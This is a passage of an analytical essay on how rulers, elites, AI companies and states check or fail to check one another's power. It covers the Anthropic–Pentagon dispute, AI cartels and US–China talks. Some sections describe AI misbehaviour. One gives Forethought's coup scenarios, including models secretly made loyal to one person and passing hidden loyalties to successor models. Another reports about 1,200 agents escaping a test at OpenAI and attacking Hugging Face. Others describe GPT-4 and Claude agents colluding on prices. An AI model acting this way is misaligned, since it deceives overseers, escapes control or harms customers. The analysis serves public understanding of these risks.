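Her comparison of Guinea and Tanzania shows why succession rules and stable senior posts matter. Both countries had a single ruling party, a parliament and regular elections after independence. Guinea's president, Sékou Touré, often left the post of defence minister empty, and the constitution had no clear procedure for replacing him. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party. In Tanzania, presidents kept senior ministers in place, and the constitution limited presidents to two terms and named the vice-president as successor.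 The same party has governed Tanzania since independence.

Meng tested the theory on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from independence to 2010. She looked for constitutional rules on succession and for stable appointments to posts such as vice-president and defence minister. Leaders who started out strong were less likely to adopt these limits. Weak leaders who adopted them faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who didn't. Term limits mattered much less, according to Wescott's review of *Constraining Dictatorship* (2021), because they don't identify an heir.

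Meng judges a leader's initial strength mainly by how he came to power, which is the least reliable part of the test. Wescott counts founding fathers and coup leaders as strong. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's founding president, seems to belong in that group, but the limits date from his time in office. Geddes and coauthors also think some coup leaders start out weak, because they have to retire from the army to win their colleagues' support.

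The two studies seem to disagree about whether sharing power makes a dictator safer. They can both be right if dictators who can safely take all the power do so, while those who would provoke a coup by trying are better off sharing it.

Tanzania's succession rules have protected its politicians more than its public. When President John Magufuli died in 2021, Vice-President Samia Suluhu Hassan took over peacefully, as the constitution required. In October 2025 she won about 98% of the presidential vote after her main challengers were kept off the ballot. The UN human rights office later reported that hundreds of people had died in the crackdown on protests.

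### How Soviet leaders removed two of their own

Lavrentiy Beria's colleagues needed the army's help to arrest him in June 1953, because his ministry controlled the Kremlin guards. They brought in Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other officers, who seized Beria at a meeting while tanks moved into Moscow. The party then put the secret police under closer control.

In June 1957 most members of the Presidium, the party's top committee, voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could do that. Zhukov's military aircraft helped bring its members to Moscow, and they sided with Khrushchev. He dismissed Zhukov four months later.

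Khrushchev's opponents were better prepared in October 1964. They had talked to Central Committee members in advance and won over the head of the KGB, the secret police. Officials had good reason to want Khrushchev gone because he had split local party organisations in two and required regular turnover in party posts. His colleagues called him back from holiday and made him resign, and the Central Committee approved. He kept a pension and a house in the country.

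The Central Committee also decided that nobody should again be both party leader and prime minister, as Khrushchev had been. This was an attempt to bind his successors too, and no later Soviet leader held both posts. But it didn't stop Leonid Brezhnev from gradually outranking his colleagues, and he remained leader until he died in 1982, long after his health had failed.

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that power struggles after Stalin and Mao depended more on personal prestige, damaging information and control of armed men than on party rules. Beria's arrest fits this argument well. The Central Committee's approval also mattered in the struggles of 1957 and 1964, but the winning side had help from the army in 1957 and from the KGB in 1964.

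### How Chinese leaders lost their check on Xi Jinping

Mao Zedong's successors also began by arresting rivals, the radical Gang of Four, in 1976. They then tried to prevent another Mao. The constitution of 1982 limited presidents to two terms, though the more powerful posts of party leader and military chairman never had a term limit. The party gradually set retirement ages and began to hold regular meetings. But Deng Xiaoping and other elders still made the final decisions, and they forced out two party leaders in the 1980s.

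Svolik's 2012 book described leadership changes in China as regular and institutionalised. Xi Jinping became party leader that November and immediately took over the military chairmanship, which his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had waited almost two years to get. An anti-corruption campaign then brought down a former security chief and two retired generals who had been among the most powerful men in the army.

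Corruption was common enough to make each case believable, so other officials could hope the cases had nothing to do with them. This resembles the small, ambiguous steps in Svolik's model. By the time the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit in March 2018, officials could no longer protest safely. But many senior officials may have wanted a stronger leader, because they thought Hu had let corruption and factions get out of hand. We can't tell from such a lopsided vote how many of them agreed and how many were afraid.

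Xi Jinping began a third term as leader of China's Communist Party in 2022 and filled its top committee with allies. He has since removed many of his own appointees. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Rumours had circulated that summer that the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, was taking power from Xi. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang was under investigation. That left only Xi and one general of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022.

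China now looks like an established autocracy by Svolik's definition. The purges may also have made Xi less secure, since other officers can see that Zhang's long ties to Xi's family didn't save him. But officers who wanted to act against Xi would first have to find one another, and a general who sounds out a colleague can't know whether the colleague will report him.

### Ruling families in the Gulf

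In 1964 senior Saudi princes and religious scholars deposed King Saud and replaced him with his half-brother Faisal. Saud had spent wildly and quarrelled with Faisal, and the family had twice made him hand over the running of the government. They deposed him when he tried to get his powers back. Oil paid for most of the government, so the king they restrained depended very little on taxing his people.

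Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999) explains how such families work. Relatives of the ruler hold the most important ministries in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They compete for the throne but join the winner, because they will keep good jobs if the family stays in power and lose everything if it falls. The kings of Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran kept their relatives out of the cabinet and lost their thrones to coups or revolutions. Three of those four countries had oil too, so oil alone can't explain why the Gulf families survived. But the Gulf monarchies also had small populations and powerful foreign protectors, and Saudi Arabia sent troops when protesters threatened Bahrain's monarchy in 2011.

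Few other dictatorships could copy this arrangement. Meng's *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* finds that hereditary succession was very rare in dictatorships between 1946 and 2015.

Even in Saudi Arabia, power-sharing within the royal family did not last. For decades, different branches of the family had controlled the army, the National Guard and the interior ministry's forces, so no prince could easily overpower the rest. King Salman made his son Mohammed defence minister in 2015. In June 2017 Salman dismissed the crown prince, who ran the interior ministry, and gave Mohammed the title. A council of princes created to settle the succession approved the change by 31 votes to 3. That November the government detained the head of the National Guard along with other princes and businessmen, and no branch of the family fought back.

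## Would AI leave several elites with power that a ruler could not seize?

The Saudi princes who commanded their own forces lost them because the king could dismiss a prince from his command. An English baron was harder to dislodge because the king had to besiege his castle. A government could occupy an AI company's data centres within hours, but it might never find a hidden copy of the company's best model.

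### What each holder could withhold

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. The table compares weights with the other things an elite with AI may control.

| Asset | Could the holder withhold it from a government? | Could the government take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A supplier can refuse to sell more, but the chips it has already sold keep working | It can seize chips on its own territory and block exports, but it can't quickly build a factory to make more |
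| Data centres | The owner can refuse government work or shut the site down | Yes, if the site is on its territory |
| Weights | Only until the government has a copy | It can demand or steal a copy, but the owner may keep another |
| Skilled staff | They can resign or work badly | It can stop them working more easily than it can make them work well |
| Money | The owner can move some of it abroad | It can tax, fine or freeze whatever is within its reach |
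| Access to models | The owner can close accounts on its own servers | It can order the owner to supply it, or to cut off other customers |

Data centres are the easiest of these to take. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and their cooling equipment and power lines show up in satellite photographs. Their owners can't hide or move them. Staff could erase a model's weights before soldiers arrived, but the government would still have the chips and could run another company's model on them.

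Weights are much easier to hide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Weights can also be copied, so a ruler and a rebel company could both have the same model, whereas only one side can hold a castle. The company would still need thousands of chips to run the model for many users, so it would have to find a data centre beyond the ruler's reach, probably in another country, where it would depend on that country's ruler.

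Chips give states some power over each other because no country makes the most advanced ones alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company builds essential machines for the factories. But a country that loses its supply can keep using its existing chips for years.

A government can also pressure the people who run these companies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and President Trump called into a board meeting to press for his return. The board soon reinstated him. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites a Washington Post report that officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act of 1950 as leverage. They could not have appointed a chief executive under the act, but they could have made Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work.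 Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not feel threatened.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is the best test so far of whether a firm can refuse its own government. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either.

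Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

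Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, which was not hard. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

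Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude once the military has deployed it, or see what the military asks it to do. The limits on military use were promises in a contract, so by refusing, Anthropic mainly withheld future models and its agreement to new terms. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

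Future models did give the company some bargaining power. In April it announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using it within weeks.

In June the government showed that it could also interfere with Anthropic's other customers. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. The government lifted the controls eighteen days after imposing them.

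The courts have disagreed about the supply chain designations, which the Pentagon made under two different laws. In August Judge Lin struck down one of them, along with the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, because the government had punished the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but said they made no difference under this law. The majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked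 the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology the armed forces depend on. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company that can stop a president from using its technology to spy on citizens might also be able to block its use in their defence.

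Anthropic survived the dispute. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It had rich customers outside the government and a court willing to strike down the ban on dealing with contractors. A company under a ruler who controlled the courts would soon lose both protections. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that even in the United States, the executive can impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without much justification. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that in October Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, vowed to use export controls and other tools against companies that don't cooperate.

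So a firm could refuse to take part and stay in business, but it couldn't keep the government from getting AI. Its refusal would have mattered more if the Pentagon had had no other supplier.

### Soldiers who would not refuse

The Pentagon still needed people to act on Claude's output. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examines what would happen if AI replaced those people too. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots as capable as soldiers. It identifies three risks.

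An AI workforce loyal to a single leader would have no people in it who might refuse his orders. In August 1991 Communist hardliners in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed. Human refusal was never a dependable check, since Rome's soldiers followed Sulla when most of his officers would not. But Sulla still had to persuade his soldiers, while a commander would not need to persuade robots built to obey him.

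Soldiers who refuse orders also encourage others to refuse, and a plotter can't be sure in advance how many will. Robots running copies of the same model would probably all respond alike, so he could test one copy beforehand to see whether the rest would obey. He might not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

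Officials matter for similar reasons. A tax inspector can delay an order to ruin an opposition newspaper, and a clerk can leak it. A president with AI officials could enforce every law against his enemies and ignore his friends' offences, without needing anyone to keep quiet.

Another risk is that a chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and one of these could eventually be used in the army's weapons. Neither the ruler nor his rivals would then know whom the army obeyed. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

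The third danger is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials could have far more capable systems than everyone else, perhaps with the usual safeguards removed. If AI had replaced the company's researchers, few employees would be left to notice. The leaders could use these systems to design weapons or break into military computers. They could also use them to create the other two dangers, by planting hidden loyalties or working out how to get obedient systems into the army.

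These scenarios depend on AI becoming much more capable. In the hidden-army scenario, somebody would also have to mine metals, build factories and move robots without attracting attention. Forethought argues that automated design and manufacturing could make this faster and easier to conceal. That is possible, but a factory is about as hard to hide as a data centre.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

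Engineers could, in principle, build AI soldiers that can refuse orders. Forethought proposes training military systems to obey the law and reject orders that would help a coup. Large operations would need approval from several officials, so no single person would command enough of these systems to seize power. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that would work even if the AI's judgment failed.

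Independent auditors would examine a model's weights, training data and training code for hidden loyalties. The company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that others could detect tampering. Legislators, auditors and several companies would share access to the most powerful systems where this was safe.

A soldier AI that obeys the law still has to decide what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may both claim to be acting legally, and a court may not have ruled yet. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal. Forethought admits these difficulties, and adds that auditors might miss what a company has hidden if their AI is weaker than the company's.

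A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards. Forethought argues that they would still help because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and because other powerful people might defend the safeguards. It also expects contracts to help somewhat, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Anthropic's contract gave it limited protection. The Pentagon couldn't change the terms, so it dropped the company and tried to stop others from dealing with it.

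The advice to buy military AI from several companies has a similar drawback. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company to take over the army through hidden loyalties in its AI, but it would also make each company easier to replace if it refused an order. Anthropic would have had more leverage if it had been the Pentagon's only supplier, but a chief executive planning a coup would also have more leverage in that position.

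If a company held the off-switch for a ruler's robot army, it could stop him from misusing the army, but it could also disable the army in the middle of a war. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this power, although the company had no such switch. Governments will probably insist on holding the switch themselves, and then it could stop the head of the government only if someone else in the state controlled it.

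### How close the rivals are

Several companies can check a ruler or each other only while none of them is far ahead. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models overall.

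That estimate is now more than a year old. The Pentagon had signed up eight other suppliers by May 2026, which suggests that several companies could still do much of the same work. But Mythos suggests that one company can lead in a skill that matters to governments. Michael, who still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk, described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software vulnerabilities.

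Comparisons of released models may also understate the gaps, because companies use their newest models internally for months before selling them and may never sell the most dangerous ones. A model's score also does not directly measure a company's power over a ruler, since the company with the best model may still rent its computers from someone else.

### How quickly a lead could become dominance

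Suppose that three holders of AI have powers of 5, 4 and 3, like the stable trio in the purge model, and that the strongest doubles its power every year relative to the others. After *t* years it outweighs their combined 7 if

5 × 2ᵗ > 7, which means *t* > log₂(1.4) ≈ 0.49.

That takes about six months. If its relative power grew by only 20% a year, it would take about 22 months.

Rivals can prevent this if they copy fast enough. If they reproduce each of the leader's advances three months later, the leader never has more than three months' extra growth. At one doubling a year, that growth raises the leader's power from 5 to about 5.9, which is still less than 7. But if its power doubled every month, it would reach 40 in the same three months. A delay that is safe at today's pace could therefore be dangerous if progress became much faster.

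### Would automated research make that happen?

Forethought thinks the first company to build AI systems that can do AI research might pull away from its rivals, even if they were only a few months behind. Those systems would help build better ones, which would then do the research faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That is an early sign of this feedback, though a saving that small wouldn't leave rivals behind.

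The leading AI developer's rivals would be automating their research too. They can also hire the leading developer's staff, read published papers and train their own models on its models' answers. These ways of catching up would work less well if the leading developer stopped selling its best models and no longer needed human researchers who might leave.

Computing power may be a tighter limit. A million AI researchers can propose ideas quickly but still need chips to test them. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied AI companies' spending to see whether more research labour could make up for scarce computing power. It could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that took account of how large experiments at the frontier had become. They had data from only four companies, none of which had automated its research yet.

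If computing power is the bottleneck in AI progress, the companies and states that control chips and data centres will have leverage over even the most advanced AI developer. Otherwise, a developer could pull ahead with the chips it already has, without building new data centres that outsiders could see in satellite photographs.

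## Would a few firms or states with advanced AI restrain one another or collude?

If no AI developer pulls far ahead, and a few companies and states stay close enough in capability to hurt each other, they could use that power to stop a ruler, or one another, from taking over. They could also agree to share the gains and leave everyone else with less. Venice's nobles did both for centuries, preventing any one of them from taking over while keeping the benefits of power within their own class. Rome's triumvirs colluded to divide control of the republic among themselves.

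### Why small numbers help a cartel

Economists have a standard model of when rivals collude. Suppose *n* equal firms can earn a monopoly profit of *M* a year between them if they all keep prices high, so each gets *M*/*n*. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole of *M* for one year. After that they all compete, and nobody earns anything. A firm with a discount factor of *d*, as in the two-baron game, stays in the cartel when

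*M*/(*n*(1 − *d*)) ≥ *M*, which means *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Cheating is more tempting if the others are slow to notice. A firm that can take *M* for two years before they react will stay only if *d*² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Firms | Lowest *d* if rivals notice after one year | Lowest *d* if they notice after two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Small numbers and easy monitoring also help elites resist a ruler. If a president gives five AI companies an illegal order, their chief executives can meet in one room and agree to refuse it, and all of them will know if one gives in. The same conditions could also let them dictate the terms on which everyone else gets AI.

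A race for dominance makes both kinds of agreement harder to keep. Three firms with a *d* of 0.9 could sustain a cartel. But suppose there is a 30% chance each year that one of them wins outright and no longer needs the others. A profit of 1 next year is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today, which is below the 0.67 needed to sustain a three-firm cartel. A pact to resist a ruler would weaken for the same reason.

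### What the companies agreed to in 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This alarmed the industry, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight. That month senior employees of several leading companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development and citing "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

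On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a three-step plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The companies would then coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would eventually cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators in.

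The evaluators would help with the monitoring problem in the cartel model. A rival's prices are public, but its training runs happen inside its own data centres, so a company that slows down can't know whether the others have done the same unless someone it trusts can check.

Coordinating on the pace of AI development is legally riskier than sharing safety research. Amodei wrote that it would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. He thought those talks needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the talks were about safety, not a general slowdown.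 None of these public statements specified how much any company would slow down.

### Is a slowdown a cartel?

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs would accept a company slowing down on its own but object to rivals deciding together to do so.

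Most of the evidence in the complaint is the companies' own public statements, though companies that collude usually try to hide it. The court has not yet decided whether the companies agreed to anything. The judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate its part of the case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026).

The plaintiffs do have a point that customers can't tell whether a company is delaying a model to test it or to avoid competing with its partners. The difference may only show in how the rules treat outsiders. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the commentator aicentral's newsletter, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models. Its main example is Project Glasswing, a group that uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in important software.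 Members get a model that other companies can't buy. This restriction is probably partly a sensible precaution with a dangerous tool and partly an advantage for the members.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let companies share information about losing control of AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. According to Asianet Newsable, the bill covers warnings but not agreements about the pace of AI development.

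### Shared owners and real rivals

Some AI firms have invested in their competitors, which gives them a reason to compete less aggressively. A firm that owns a tenth of a rival loses ten cents on its stake for every dollar of profit it takes from that rival. aicentral puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at about 27% and reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Alphabet's own DeepMind laboratory.

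Ten cents in the dollar leaves the companies plenty of reason to compete, and they mostly behave like competitors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, which doesn't usually happen in a price cartel. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. The employees who signed the July letter, who were in a good position to know, also complained about too much competition.

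The four companies in the lawsuit don't control the whole market either. Meta, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers are not among them. If downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, customers can leave a cartel that charges too much or improves its models too slowly. There is good evidence of cooperation on safety, but little so far of collusion on price.

### Agreements with the president

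The companies' safety talks and price competition don't show whether they would jointly resist a government. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said he would choose someone to oversee it.

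In this accord the companies make promises to the president, whereas in Magna Carta the king made promises to his barons. The accord may make AI safer, but it does not restrain the president, and each company now has a reason to stay on good terms with the person he puts in charge.

The day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety, so it isn't evidence that regulators suspect a cartel. But it shows that the government can pressure all the companies at once while also making deals with them.

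Their response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models, filed a brief supporting the company in court. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In the two-baron game, OpenAI is the neighbour who accepts part of the seized estate. Altman said the agreement contained the same limits, which would make it less of a betrayal.

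### Programs that learn to keep prices high

AI systems may also collude without any executive asking them to. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market. On a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 100 is a monopoly's profit, pairs of programs typically earned between 70 and 90. The average fell to 64 with three sellers and 56 with four. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival cut its price in response, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This kind of punishment keeps a cartel together, and it weakened as the number of sellers rose, much as the model predicts.

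Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, but Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that language models need almost none. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. Each agent could see past prices and leave notes for itself, and none was told to collude. Prices settled above the competitive level under both of the two sets of instructions tested, with 21 trials of each. Prices were lower under the set that included a reminder that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Some agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars.

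In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending machine businesses and could communicate with one another. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to make money, emailed its competitors to suggest common prices, and they agreed.

These experiments matter for antitrust law because prosecutors usually look for an agreement, and two GPT-4 agents may collude without one. They provide very little evidence about politics, such as whether an agent that has learned not to start a price war would help a president arrest his opponents. The sellers in the experiments could not disarm each other, no government could threaten them, and none of them could win the whole market for good.

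### Threatening a rival's data centres

States can restrain each other by means that companies lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other with threats of sabotage. A state that built AI far beyond human ability might gain the means to disarm its rivals, for example by finding all their nuclear submarines. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could first hack into it to spoil the training and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. A government that expects this has less to gain from starting such a project.

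Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI states. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

The scheme partly avoids the barons' coordination problem, because one state might be able to wreck a data centre on its own. But each state might still prefer that another risk retaliation.

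Critics of the proposal doubt that a state would know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a rival might not notice a better algorithm running in an existing data centre. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under this proposal a government would have to attack first, based on an estimate of a rival's progress, and a false alarm could start a war. Katzke and Futerman pointed out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), written before the proposal, that a limited strike might tempt a state because it could hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.

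Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence has never depended on perfectly clear red lines, and that spies can learn a good deal about a large project. Their case is reasonable as long as computing power is the main limit on AI progress.

### Would two states rather race or wait?

Katzke and Futerman think that states could do better than threaten each other. They describe a race to build superintelligent AI as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the payoffs in an unusual order. Read in the usual way, it would make holding back best whatever the rival did.)

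If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%, but this low threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose that racing alone is worth 9, and being left behind is worth −10 because the winner can dictate terms. The states still face a trust dilemma, since holding back together is worth 10 and racing alone is worth only 9, but each must now be about 92% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

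So we can't tell whether the states can escape the race just by calling it a trust dilemma. They need some way to check on each other, and the more harmful it would be to be deceived, the more reliable the checks must be. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need a great deal of energy and equipment that outsiders could monitor, but those needs would also make the project easy to bomb.

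### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to start talking about these dangers. According to both governments' statements, set out in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they will exchange views on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. Neither statement includes any limits or a right to inspect.

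In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing AI models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to advance the talks at a meeting in Shenzhen that month. He also said the two countries would keep competing, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

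If the states did come to rely on threats of sabotage, a hotline would let a government explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. It would not show either side whether the other was holding back.

States could also collude. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Few people would object to that aim, but two governments that could track every advanced chip could also keep chips from anyone else, including countries that merely compete with them.

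### Restrained abroad and unrestrained at home

Even if deterrence between states worked perfectly, it would give their citizens little protection. Nuclear weapons helped deter the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe, but they did not stop it from crushing the Hungarian uprising in 1956 or imprisoning its own dissidents. A state has a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project that could disarm it, but much less reason to risk war over one used to watch or arrest people in another country.

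Katzke and Futerman argue that winning an AI race could be just as dangerous for the winner's own citizens. If an AI system could defeat a foreign superpower, the few people who controlled it could also use it to defeat everyone else in their own country. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States. A race would make this more likely because the government would build the system quickly and in secret.

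Stable deterrence could even weaken restraints at home. Like Myerson's ruler who expects no challengers, a ruler who no longer feared attack from abroad would have less reason to keep his promises to his supporters.

### One developer or several?

If outside rivals can't protect a country's citizens, the number of AI developers inside the country matters more. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that most of today's powerful people might lose to a rival, so they share nearly everyone's interest in preventing a few people from gaining total control. With several developers, more of these powerful people would have the means to resist.

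There may not be several AI developers for long if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly. A model is very expensive to train but costs little to run for each additional question. A company with more users can also collect more data, use it to build a better model and attract still more users.

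Goldstein and Salib disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They argue that companies now compete to build the best simulated environments for models to practise in, rather than to gather the most data. They add that the industry has few firms but innovates quickly, and that some market power may help because it rewards innovation. Rivals have caught up quickly since GPT-4, which so far supports their view.

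But their argument is about prices and innovation, so it doesn't rule out political collusion. By the formula above, four firms need a *d* of only 0.75 to act like a monopoly. The developers may also depend on a more concentrated industry. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies.

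Others would prefer a single government-supervised project. A US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Merging the companies' efforts would stop them from racing each other and give inspectors one place to watch, but it would also put the most powerful AI in the hands of whoever ran the project.

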